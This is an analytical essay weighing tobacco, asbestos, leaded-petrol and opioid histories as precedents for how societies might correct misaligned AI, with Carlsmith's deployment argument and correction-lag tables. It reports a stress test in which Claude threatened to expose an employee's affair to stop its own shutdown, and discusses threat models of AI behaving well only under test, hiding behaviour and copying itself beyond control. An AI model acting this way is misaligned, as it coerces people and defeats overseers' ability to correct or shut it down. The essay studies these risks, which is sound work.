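# Slow harm, sudden failure and the limits of tobacco-style precedents for AI misalignment

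## The comparison with harmful consumer products, and where it may fail

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Few people would knowingly buy a machine that works against them, so it is not obvious how such a system would come into wide use. One common answer is that companies have sold harmful products widely before. Cigarette makers kept selling cigarettes for decades after the evidence that smoking kills had become strong. Firms that dealt in asbestos, leaded petrol and prescription opioids have similar records.

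The harm in those cases was chronic, building up over years of repeated exposure or use. Some of it also had a long latency, meaning that it appeared long after exposure. Courts and regulators did eventually step in, so people can cite the same histories as evidence both that firms will sell harmful products and that societies catch up with the firms that do. Whether a society would catch up with misaligned AI depends on how the harm would unfold and how fast anyone could respond.

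### The argument from precedent

The argument is roughly that AI companies may deploy misaligned systems if the systems are useful in the short run, for the same reason that several industries sold products they knew, or had good reason to believe, were hurting people. Those industries made money at once, while the injuries came later and fell mostly on others. AI companies also earn money as soon as a system is useful, and much of the damage from a misaligned system could likewise come later and fall on others.

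History shows that the profit motive can be strong enough for firms to sell a product they believe to be dangerous, even when it kills many people. But people choose tobacco and asbestos as examples because those cases went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often firms hold back such a product despite the profit.

The sellers also differ in what they know. Unlike a cigarette that causes cancer, a misaligned AI system is by definition not working as its maker designed it. Tobacco executives had to decide whether to keep selling a product whose harm was well established, while an AI executive would more often be acting on a suspicion. This weakens the parallel with deceit, but probably not the parallel with ordinary commercial pressure, since a suspicion is easier to set aside than a proven fact.

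### Carlsmith's version: the benefits come first

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion from the incentives alone in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper deals with a narrower class of systems: those that make plans, have a fairly accurate picture of the world, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He worries that such a system would be misaligned in a particular way, seeking power over people in ways nobody intended.

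Carlsmith begins with the reasons nobody should want to deploy a misaligned AI system. A house-cleaning robot that kills the family cat will not sell. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs, and airlines cancelled orders worth tens of billions more. Carlsmith accepts all this, and concludes that the systems to worry about are those that do well in testing, are clearly useful, and seek power only in circumstances the tests did not cover, rather than those that blatantly misbehave.

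He then splits the decision to deploy into what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they count. Carlsmith gives this as a diagram, but it is easy to put into symbols. The decision-makers deploy if

(1 − p) × B + p × (b − c) > A

where p is the probability they assign to the system being misaligned, B is the benefit if it is aligned, b is the benefit they still collect if it is misaligned, c is the cost of the misbehaviour so far as they count it, and A is the value of the best alternative, such as further testing or dropping the project.

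Much of the argument depends on b. A system that will seek power later can still make a profit or help cure a disease in the meantime, and its developers may also expect to contain whatever goes wrong. The other weak point is c, because a company counts mainly the costs it bears itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B and b are both 10, that p is 10%, and that dropping the project is worth 0. If the company expects to bear a cost of 50, deployment is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to it, and it goes ahead. If the cost to everyone is 1,000, deployment is worth −90 to society.

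Competition makes this worse by lowering A, since waiting is worth less when a rival is about to launch. The value of p may also be too low, because tests cannot cover every situation a system will meet, and a capable system with aims of its own might behave well in testing in order to be deployed.

Carlsmith illustrates the pressure to use dangerous AI with a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, who will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. Everyone knows that the chimpanzees might seize power if they got the chance. He thinks that in a pandemic the pressure to use them would be very hard to resist, and that people who refused would lose out to those who didn't.

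Carlsmith states several limits to the case. A tobacco executive could choose not to smoke, but the developer of a sufficiently dangerous AI system can't opt out of the consequences, which is a real reason for restraint. He answers that any single deployment may add only a little to the total risk, so each firm can find it reasonable to go ahead while the risks accumulate across all of them. He also points to the pharmaceutical industry, where firms compete hard without an evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability keep minimum safety standards high. Whether AI will look more like pharmaceuticals or tobacco is an empirical question. The incentives support the claim that firms may deploy dangerous AI systems, but are not enough to show that they will.

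### Who makes the comparison now

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, drew the tobacco comparison in an interview with Anderson Cooper for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025. He cited cigarette companies as firms that knew of dangers and kept quiet about them. According to Fortune (2025), he also told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI, and argued for regulation.

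Amodei's lesson from tobacco is about disclosure, and AI firms have sometimes been more open than tobacco firms were. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a stress test in which Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an employee was having an affair and that the company was about to shut Claude down. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic disclosed this, along with its finding that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did the same. It says that Claude stopped doing this after changes were made. A cigarette maker of the 1950s probably would not have volunteered anything similar. Still, the argument from precedent concerns what firms sell, and a firm can keep selling a product after disclosing its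 dangers.

Critics of the AI industry disagree about how it resembles earlier harmful industries. The cognitive scientist Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public as those industries did, and recommends *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies on ignored hazards. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives are doing nearly the opposite of what tobacco executives did. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to call for more research, which let them cast doubt on present harm for years. AI executives instead talk up future catastrophe, which Kayser-Bril thinks draws attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other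 documented harms.

His account of their motives is a guess, as he partly admits. The contrast in behaviour still matters, because manufactured doubt helped slow tobacco regulation. If AI firms concede the danger in advance, that source of delay might shrink. But it persists for harms already in court. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a recent trial that the evidence against their products was too weak.

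The press now uses the phrase "Big Tobacco moment" for lawsuits. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, reports its use for the trial that Meta and YouTube lost in March 2026. The legal theory in that trial, that a company's design choices made its product harmful, also appears in chatbot suits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, according to the article. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, adds a suit by the state of Florida against OpenAI. The psychiatrist Allen Frances finds the tobacco precedent encouraging because the industry lost in the end. In Psychiatric Times' *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, he hopes the courts will rein in AI companies as they did tobacco and opioid firms after governments had failed to.

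### The objection: correction took time

It is hard to take comfort from that ending because it took so long to arrive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put this objection to the New York City Council on 5 October. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, he thinks the industry's habit of moving fast and fixing things later works for a photo-sharing app but "does not work for building the most powerful technology ever built".

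Coxon believes that, on the current path, humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI. Carlsmith was far less pessimistic, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Even if Coxon's odds are too high, the objection holds as long as some kinds of harm leave no opportunity to fix things afterwards and there is a real chance that one of them will happen.

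The opposing attitude came up at the same hearing. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies about a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that some risks are clearly unacceptable, but that it is important to get the technology to as many people as possible. Societies make Altman's bargain all the time with cars and medicines. They accept some losses, learn from them and tighten the rules. The bargain is reasonable as long as the losses leave a society able to learn from them and tighten the rules.

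From here on, "correction" means noticing that a product or system does harm and stopping it by withdrawal, redesign, court order or regulation. Correction can happen after the harm has begun only if four conditions hold. The tobacco case met all four, though slowly.

- Somebody can observe the harm. Smokers fell ill in numbers that doctors and statisticians could count, although linking the illness to its cause took work. An AI system that can predict what its overseers look for may behave well wherever they are looking.
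- People remain who can complain. Smokers, their families and the governments that paid for their treatment all did. The condition sounds too obvious to mention, but the worst outcome that Carlsmith considers, the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, would leave nobody in a position to bring a case.
- Courts can reach a defendant. Cigarette companies had offices and large assets, as the main chatbot companies do now. A court can't summon a runaway AI system, and the firm that built it might be unable to pay for what it did.
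- Somebody can withdraw the product. Carlsmith describes an easy case, in which a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In his hard case, the system has already hacked into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them.

The current chatbot lawsuits satisfy these conditions fairly well. Families say that they have seen the harm, they have sued identifiable companies, and those companies can change or remove their products. The tobacco precedent is a good guide to such cases, but a much poorer one to a system that hides its behaviour or resists being switched off. The chatbot cases are also only partly about misalignment, since the plaintiffs mostly blame the companies' deliberate design choices.

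Some campaigners have decided to seek a remedy before advanced AI causes harm (*ex ante*) rather than afterwards (*ex post*), as happened with tobacco. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued to stop the development of advanced AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

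### Speed and reversibility

How fast a harm arrives and whether anyone can still stop it once it has begun are separate questions, since slow and sudden harms can each be stoppable or unstoppable. People often conflate the two when they describe the difference between tobacco and AI as one between chronic and sudden harm.

| | The harm builds up slowly | The harm comes suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| People can still stop the cause | Cigarettes: disease follows years of smoking, and a government can restrict or ban sales at any time | An aircraft defect: a crash kills hundreds in minutes, and regulators can ground the remaining planes |
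| People can no longer stop the cause or its spread | A collapsed fishery: decades of overfishing push the stock below the level from which it readily recovers | An escaped pathogen: once it spreads widely, no order from the laboratory or the government can recall it |

Harm is irreversible in this sense if nobody can stop its cause or spread once it has begun. The harm from cigarettes does not meet this definition, even though a smoker's death cannot be undone, because a legislature can end cigarette sales and spare people who would otherwise have started. Plane crashes do not meet it either, because future passengers can still be protected after a crash kills those on board.

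The fishery fits the comparison least well of the four cases. Canada closed the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992, but the government could not stop the collapse that fishing had already set in motion, and the stock stayed far below its former size for decades.

Carlsmith makes a related comparison between plane crashes and engineered viruses. The damage from a crash is limited and passive, whereas a virus that escapes from a laboratory gets harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks that power-seeking AI systems would be more like the virus. If so, the tobacco precedent's row in the table is a bigger problem than its column. Showing that AI harm will be gradual does not show that anyone will be able to correct it, as the fishery illustrates, and a sudden failure may still be correctable.

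### The warning-window test

Speed still matters, but only relative to the speed of the response. Two lengths of time capture this, and both start from the first recognisable sign of harm. The correction lag, L, runs from that sign to a measure that stops the harm. The warning window, W, runs from the same sign to the point after which nobody can stop the harm any more. Later correction is possible only if

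W > L

that is, only if the warning window is longer than the correction lag.

The window never closed for cigarettes, because a ban on sales would have worked at any time, even after a lag of several decades. With a pathogen, the window may last only weeks, and health authorities can be too late even if they respond faster than any tobacco regulator did. Latency can make W zero or negative, meaning that the point of no return has been reached by the time the first recognisable sign appears. Only measures taken before that point can then help.

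The lag also varies a good deal, depending on who has to act and whether they want to. Carlsmith, crediting a suggestion by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, notes that a firm can decide quickly to recall a product, even where research and broader policy take much longer to absorb a warning. A company that wants to switch off its own misbehaving system might do so within hours, while a legislature that has to overcome an industry's objections might need decades.

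The test is a simplification made for this text. It treats the first recognisable sign as a definite date, although people usually agree on that date only in hindsight. It also treats stopping as a single event, although smoking has declined by degrees. It assumes that the window and the lag are independent, which might not be true of a capable AI system, since one that conceals its behaviour while copying itself could lengthen the lag and shorten the window at the same time. W > L is also only a necessary condition and doesn't measure the harm done during the lag, when cigarettes, which pass the test easily, killed millions of people.

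## Decades of delay: tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and opioids

The four products people most often cite as precedents for AI each took decades to correct. The table dates the same five milestones for each, with the years since the first credible warning in brackets.

| | Tobacco | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | Opioids (OxyContin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1950 | 1898 | 1922 | 2000 |
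| Scientific agreement | 1964 (14) | 1930 on asbestosis (32); 1964 on mesothelioma (66) | about 1977 (55) | about 2011 (11) |
| First lawsuit for victims | 1954 (4) | 1929 (31) | none of importance | 2001 (1) |
| First important plaintiff victory | 1988, reversed in 1990 (38) | 1973 (75) | none | 2007, a criminal plea (7) |
| Binding remedy | 1998 settlement (48) | 1999 ban in Britain (101); 2024 partial ban in the US (126) | 1976 US ruling (54); last country stops in 2021 (99) | 2026 settlement (26) |

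Some of these dates are judgement calls. German researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1939, and counting from then would add 11 years to the tobacco lag. Counting from the first government study of asbestos workers, in 1930, would cut the British asbestos lag to 69 years. The asbestos column also mixes countries, since the early warnings and the ban are British and the lawsuits are American. The opioid lag would be only seven years if the 2007 guilty plea counted as the remedy, but the plea didn't stop the harm, as American doctors kept writing more opioid prescriptions until about 2012.

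### Tobacco

In 1950, research teams in Britain and the United States compared lung cancer patients with other hospital patients and found far more heavy smokers among those with cancer. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who ran the British study, then asked tens of thousands of British doctors about their smoking and tracked their deaths. Their first results, in 1954, also linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

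American smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954. Over the next forty years they brought more than 800 claims and won only two at trial, and appeal courts reversed both verdicts. The companies argued that nobody had proved the link between smoking and cancer, and also that smokers knew the risk and had chosen to take it. Each defence persuaded juries, although the two are hard to reconcile.

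Rose Cipollone of New Jersey, who had smoked since she was sixteen, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. Her lawyer, Marc Edell, obtained about 300,000 pages of internal company documents, including evidence that the companies had research going back to the 1940s suggesting that cigarettes were addictive and might cause cancer. In 1988, a jury awarded her husband $400,000 but found Cipollone 80% at fault for choosing to smoke. An appeal court threw out the award in 1990, and her husband died five days later. In 1992, the Supreme Court allowed some claims to go ahead, but the family then dropped the case.

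Litigation against the tobacco companies changed in 1994, when Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. More than 40 states brought such suits. A $368.5 billion national deal needed approval from Congress, which rejected it in 1998. That November, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. The companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards, publish documents from the litigation and disband three industry bodies, including the Tobacco Institute.

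In 2006, the federal government won its case against the tobacco companies when Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had broken racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about smoking. A higher court had already barred her from making them give up past profits, so her main remedy was to order them to publish corrective statements. The companies fought over the wording until 2017, when the first statements appeared in newspapers.

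### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, nobody refuted or acted on her report or the two that followed from her colleagues.

In 1899, a London doctor named Montague Murray saw an asbestos worker who said he was the only one of the ten people in his workroom still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now did more to keep dust down, which made the disease less likely. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases without checking what had happened to the other nine workers. But by 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

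The British government finally commissioned a proper study of asbestos workers, published in 1930. It examined 363 of them and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter. The disease affected 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more and none of those who had done so for less than four. Regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and by 1968 inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them.

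The link between asbestos and cancer took longer to establish. In 1955, Doll found that long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. He published the finding even though the company's directors tried to stop him. Five years later, doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some of them only as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

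In the United States, a worker, Anna Pirskowski, sued the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville in 1929. The company settled her case and ten others in 1933 for $30,000 in total, and the workers' lawyer promised to bring no more. The decisive ruling came forty years later, in the case of Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas for 33 years. He sued in 1969 and died of mesothelioma before the trial. In 1973, a federal appeal court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld the verdict for his widow. It held that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know about its product, and must warn the people who use it. Thousands of suits followed, and Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while it was still profitable.

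Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, and the European Union told its members to do so by 2005. The United States still has only a partial ban. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to phase out most uses in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that it was the least burdensome option (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In 2024, the EPA banned several uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos Americans still import and use.

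Industry groups challenged the new rule as too strict, and unions and health groups challenged it as too weak. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports that the court dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026 because none of the groups had shown that the rule injured it or its members. The rule stays in force, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the agency's rule on a solvent, methylene chloride, made under the same statute. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* compares the damage that decision could do to chemical regulation with that of the 1991 decision. So the American ban may still be at risk, 128 years after Deane's report.

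### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol drew a health warning before drivers could buy it. General Motors had found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In 1922, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would settle on busy streets. When the Surgeon General raised the matter with the company, its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but conceded that nobody had done any experiments.

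*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes how workers at a Standard Oil site in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate in October 1924. Five died and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more workers died at two other plants that made the additive. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference.

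Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger. The head of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". The conference lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied the risk, but the committee had only seven months and examined just 252 people. It found no good grounds for a ban, warned that wider use or longer exposure might change that conclusion, and urged the government to keep studying the matter. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

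In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson broke this monopoly. He had come across lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, and he showed that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead in their bodies as their pre-industrial ancestors. The Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended its own.

Engineering was a major reason for the move away from leaded petrol. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters to its new cars to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins catalytic converters. The EPA's medical officers still wanted a rule based on health, in case somebody invented a converter that could withstand lead. The agency issued a health-based rule in December 1973, after a campaign group sued to force a decision. Ethyl and the chemical company DuPont then challenged the rule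 in court. They won at first but lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that regulation under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm it is meant to prevent.

Leaded petrol is the only one of the four cases in which the binding measure came before scientific agreement. Use of lead in American petrol fell by half between 1976 and 1980, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. Other countries followed much more slowly. Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

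### Opioids

In 1996, Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, and told doctors that the slow release made it less likely to be abused. Patients soon learned that crushing the pill released the whole dose at once. In February 2000, the federal prosecutor for Maine wrote to warn the state's doctors about abuse of the drug. West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001 and settled in 2004 for $10 million.

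A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction. It and three executives agreed to pay about $635 million, but Purdue kept selling the drug. In 2011, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described deaths from prescription painkillers as an epidemic. State attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Purdue in 2016, and Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits.

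Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy took almost seven years. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026), a court approved a plan in 2021 under which the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, would pay $4.3 billion and receive lifetime protection from lawsuits. Several states appealed, and in 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that protection. The replacement plan, worth $7.4 billion, took effect on 1 May 2026. A federal court had sentenced Purdue three days earlier. KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* puts the penalties at $5.5 billion.

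Purdue no longer exists, and the Sacklers are permanently barred from selling opioids in the United States. The drugs are still on sale, now made by a new company, Knoa Pharma, which operates under an independent monitor and may not advertise its opioids or lobby, according to the New York Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*. Other firms are still settling cases. In October 2026, the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle a federal suit from 2024, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026).

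### How correction worked

Correction began with studies of large groups. A doctor cannot tell from one patient whether smoking caused a tumour, since some people who never smoke also get lung cancer. Doll and Hill could link smoking to the disease only because they had hundreds of patients to compare. The asbestos studies also needed large groups. When a manufacturer refused the American physician Irving Selikoff access to its records, he used a trade union's instead. He examined 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years of exposure and found that 339 had asbestosis.

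Counting harms also requires a comparison group that has not been exposed. Lead was hard to study because almost everybody had some in their body. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the lead industry funded, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and inferred that lead was natural and harmless. His critics pointed out that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, but Patterson's work implied that even they were contaminated. A similar problem could arise with any technology that nearly everyone uses.

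Lawsuits then produced evidence of what the companies knew, which epidemiology can't provide. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Documents obtained this way can help later plaintiffs even if the first one loses. Cipollone's family never collected any money, but her case put internal tobacco papers in front of a jury for the first time. A leak from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1994 revealed thousands more pages, and the state suits then forced the release of millions of pages. Judge Kessler relied heavily on such documents in her 2006 ruling.

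Litigation in the 1970s also uncovered letters from the 1930s in which executives discussed keeping the dangers of asbestos out of the trade press. The letters badly damaged the companies' defence that they hadn't known. Purdue and the Sacklers must now publish more than 30 million documents, but too late to help with the correction. Victims of leaded petrol brought no comparable series of suits, and its history came out later. American drivers had already stopped using it when The Nation (2000) published an investigation based on newly uncovered company and government papers.

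The third ingredient was the money and legal powers of the states. An individual smoker had to prove that cigarettes caused her own cancer, and the jury could blame her for smoking. A state suing over its medical bills only had to show what smoking cost across its population, and it couldn't be blamed for smokers' choices. States also had the money to keep litigating against companies that had worn down private plaintiffs for forty years. Fifty-five attorneys general, representing states and territories, signed the Purdue settlement.

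State involvement also had drawbacks. Payments under the tobacco settlement depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so states lose income when people smoke less. Governments can also use settlement money to cover budget shortfalls. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a dispute in Washington, D.C., over whether opioid settlement money should pay for existing responsibilities or new programmes.

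Correcting these harms depended on there being many victims. Statisticians needed thousands of them, lawyers needed a succession of plaintiffs who could afford to lose, and the states needed years of medical bills. Chronic harm produced all three. A misaligned AI system would have to do harm many times before anyone could correct it in the same way.

### Latency as an obstacle to correction

The long latency of these diseases was one of the main reasons the response was slow, although people sometimes treat slow harm as easier to manage because it leaves time to respond.

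Gee and Greenberg describe a trap they call the "latency lacuna". Suppose a cancer takes 25 years to appear and a factory keeps reducing its dust. A study in 1955 can measure only the effect of the dust workers breathed in 1930, and the owner can truthfully reply that the air is much cleaner now. Nobody can test whether the air of 1955 is safe until 1980, when the air will be cleaner still and the owner can give the same reply. Murray offered this reassurance in 1906. In 1964, a study of workers from the cleaner parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that the danger might have been completely eliminated, but too little time had passed for anybody to know.

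Short studies made slow harm even harder to detect. At the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, an Ohio health official, Emery Hayhurst, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. Few people then knew that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Studies of current workers were also biased, because they missed those who had died or left through illness. Gee, who visited asbestos factories in the 1980s as a union adviser, recalls workers pointing to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party.

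A long delay also lets other causes accumulate. By the time an asbestos worker developed lung cancer, he had usually smoked for decades. In one study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five and smoking alone by about ten, but the two together multiplied it by more than fifty. Asbestos companies could therefore blame cigarettes even though asbestos was killing large numbers of smokers.

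Firms took advantage of the delay. In 1953 the cigarette companies agreed to call for more research, a tactic that worked because the research would plausibly take years. Needleman, whom the lead industry attacked for his studies of lead and children's intelligence, recalls a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company's economists had already ruled out spending $100 million on a substitute. Needleman concluded that the scientific debate had been a "shadow play". He was not neutral, and he was recalling a conversation over a good deal of wine, but his account fits how the industry behaved.

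The opioid history is a useful comparison because an overdose kills within hours and a toxicology test can identify the drug. Scientific agreement came 11 years after the warning. Both that interval and the overall lag were the shortest of the four cases, which fits the idea that latency slows correction. But OxyContin was also the most recent product, and the states suing Purdue had already learned from tobacco how to sue an industry, so four cases can't separate the effect of short latency from the effect of coming later.

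Latency explains only part of the delay. The tobacco settlement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report, and the British asbestos ban came 35 years after experts agreed on the cause of mesothelioma. During those years, the remaining obstacles were money, jobs and politics. Sudden, visible harm doesn't always bring lasting correction either. Leaded petrol was taken off the market for about a year after workers died in 1924, but the industry then persuaded the authorities that the danger was confined to factories.

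### Did societies catch up?

The date of a binding remedy can make correction look later than it was. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 24% in 1998, before the major tobacco settlement took effect. Health warnings, taxes and smoking bans all contributed to the decline. Describing the response to tobacco as 48 years of inaction leaves out the many lives saved during that time.

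The same date can also make correction look more complete than it was. Cigarettes are still on sale, and the CDC attributes more than 480,000 American deaths a year to smoking. Under the strict definition, the correction lag ends only when a measure stops the harm, so the tobacco lag hasn't ended.

A great many people died during these delays. The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964, when an earlier Surgeon General declared the science settled. About two-thirds of those 50 years passed before the 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies.

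For asbestos, Gee and Greenberg cite a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the 35 years from about 2000, most of them from exposure that had already happened. They also cite a rare attempt to measure the harm caused by delay, a study for Greenpeace. It estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected between 1969 and 2030, or roughly 1,200 cases for each year of delay. Greenpeace wanted a ban, so the estimate may be too high, though the total number of expected cases came from the Dutch government.

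Deaths from leaded petrol are harder to count, because the main known harm was to children's brains. The Nation estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. This figure is a journalist's extrapolation from government data, and many of the exposures would have caused no visible illness. The CDC counts about 806,000 American deaths from opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2023. Purdue can't be blamed for all of these, since illegally made fentanyl caused most of the recent ones.

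Even when harm is slow, a warning may come too late to prevent all of it. A government could stop new exposure to asbestos at any time, but by the time it acted, the disease was already developing in people who felt well. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) calls these "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences. British deaths from mesothelioma were expected to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did.

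Opioids are the more troubling case because the harm spread beyond the product that started it. In 2010, Purdue changed the OxyContin pill to make it harder to crush. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula later found that heroin deaths then rose fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. Dealers sold heroin, and later fentanyl, to people who were already addicted. Withdrawing OxyContin in 2000 might have prevented much of this, but by 2010 probably no order to Purdue could have stopped it. Within about ten years of the first warning, a fairly slow harm may have spread too far to be stopped at its source.

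### Are these four cases typical?

The European Environment Agency published the best-known collection of such histories. For its 2001 report, it asked experts to identify when the early warnings about 14 hazards came and how people responded. These hazards included asbestos, X-rays and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added leaded petrol, second-hand smoke, mercury pollution at Minamata in Japan and other hazards, but neither volume covers opioids.

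The four cases look typical of the collection. Across the health hazards in the second volume, the agency finds that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, that businesses were slow and sometimes obstructive, and that independent research mattered. The preface to the first volume suggests that a lack of political will delayed action more than a lack of trusted information did. If so, learning of a danger sooner would shorten the delay by less than one might hope.

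However, the agency chose most of its cases because action came late, so we can't infer from them how often it does. Many contributors had also taken part in the disputes they describe, usually on the side giving the warnings. Needleman was one, and Gee, the union adviser, later edited the series.

The agency also looked for the opposite error. A chapter in the second volume, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, examined 88 cases in which governments were said to have regulated something harmless, and accepted only four as false alarms. This is some evidence that regulators seldom overreact. It is a poor guide to how often they act in time against a real danger, because historians rarely study products that were withdrawn before they harmed many people.

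Even this selection includes one much faster correction. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Thirteen years later, in 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them, and later tightened it into a phase-out. Only a few companies made the gases, and they could develop substitutes. The agency still expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years, because the gases already released would keep thinning the ozone layer long after production stopped.

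## Sudden failures and how quickly they were corrected

The disasters in the table suggest that sudden harm can be much easier to correct than slow harm, at least for a certain kind of failure. One might expect this if long latency helped to delay action on tobacco and asbestos for decades. People who worry about AI often assume the opposite, that a sudden failure would be harder to correct.

The figures in brackets show the time since the first recognisable sign of harm in each disaster. Stopping the harm, changing the law and compensating the victims have separate rows because they can happen years apart.

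| | Thalidomide | Boeing 737 MAX | Bhopal gas leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recognisable sign | September 1960 | October 2018 | December 1984 |
| Measure that stopped the harm | November 1961, withdrawal in Germany (14 months) | March 2019, grounding (4½ months) | None: the leak ended by itself within hours |
| New law | October 1962, US drug law (25 months) | December 2020, US law on aircraft certification (26 months) | October 1986, US law on chemical hazards (22 months) |
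| Main compensation | 1970, German settlement (about 10 years) | January 2021, fund for families (26 months) | February 1989, settlement with India (50 months) |

A new law followed in about two years each time, though with only three cases that could easily be a coincidence.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a completely safe sedative, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness too. Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The drug damages the embryo between about 20 and 36 days after conception, so the harm became visible roughly eight months later, a delay that is short only compared with that of asbestos.

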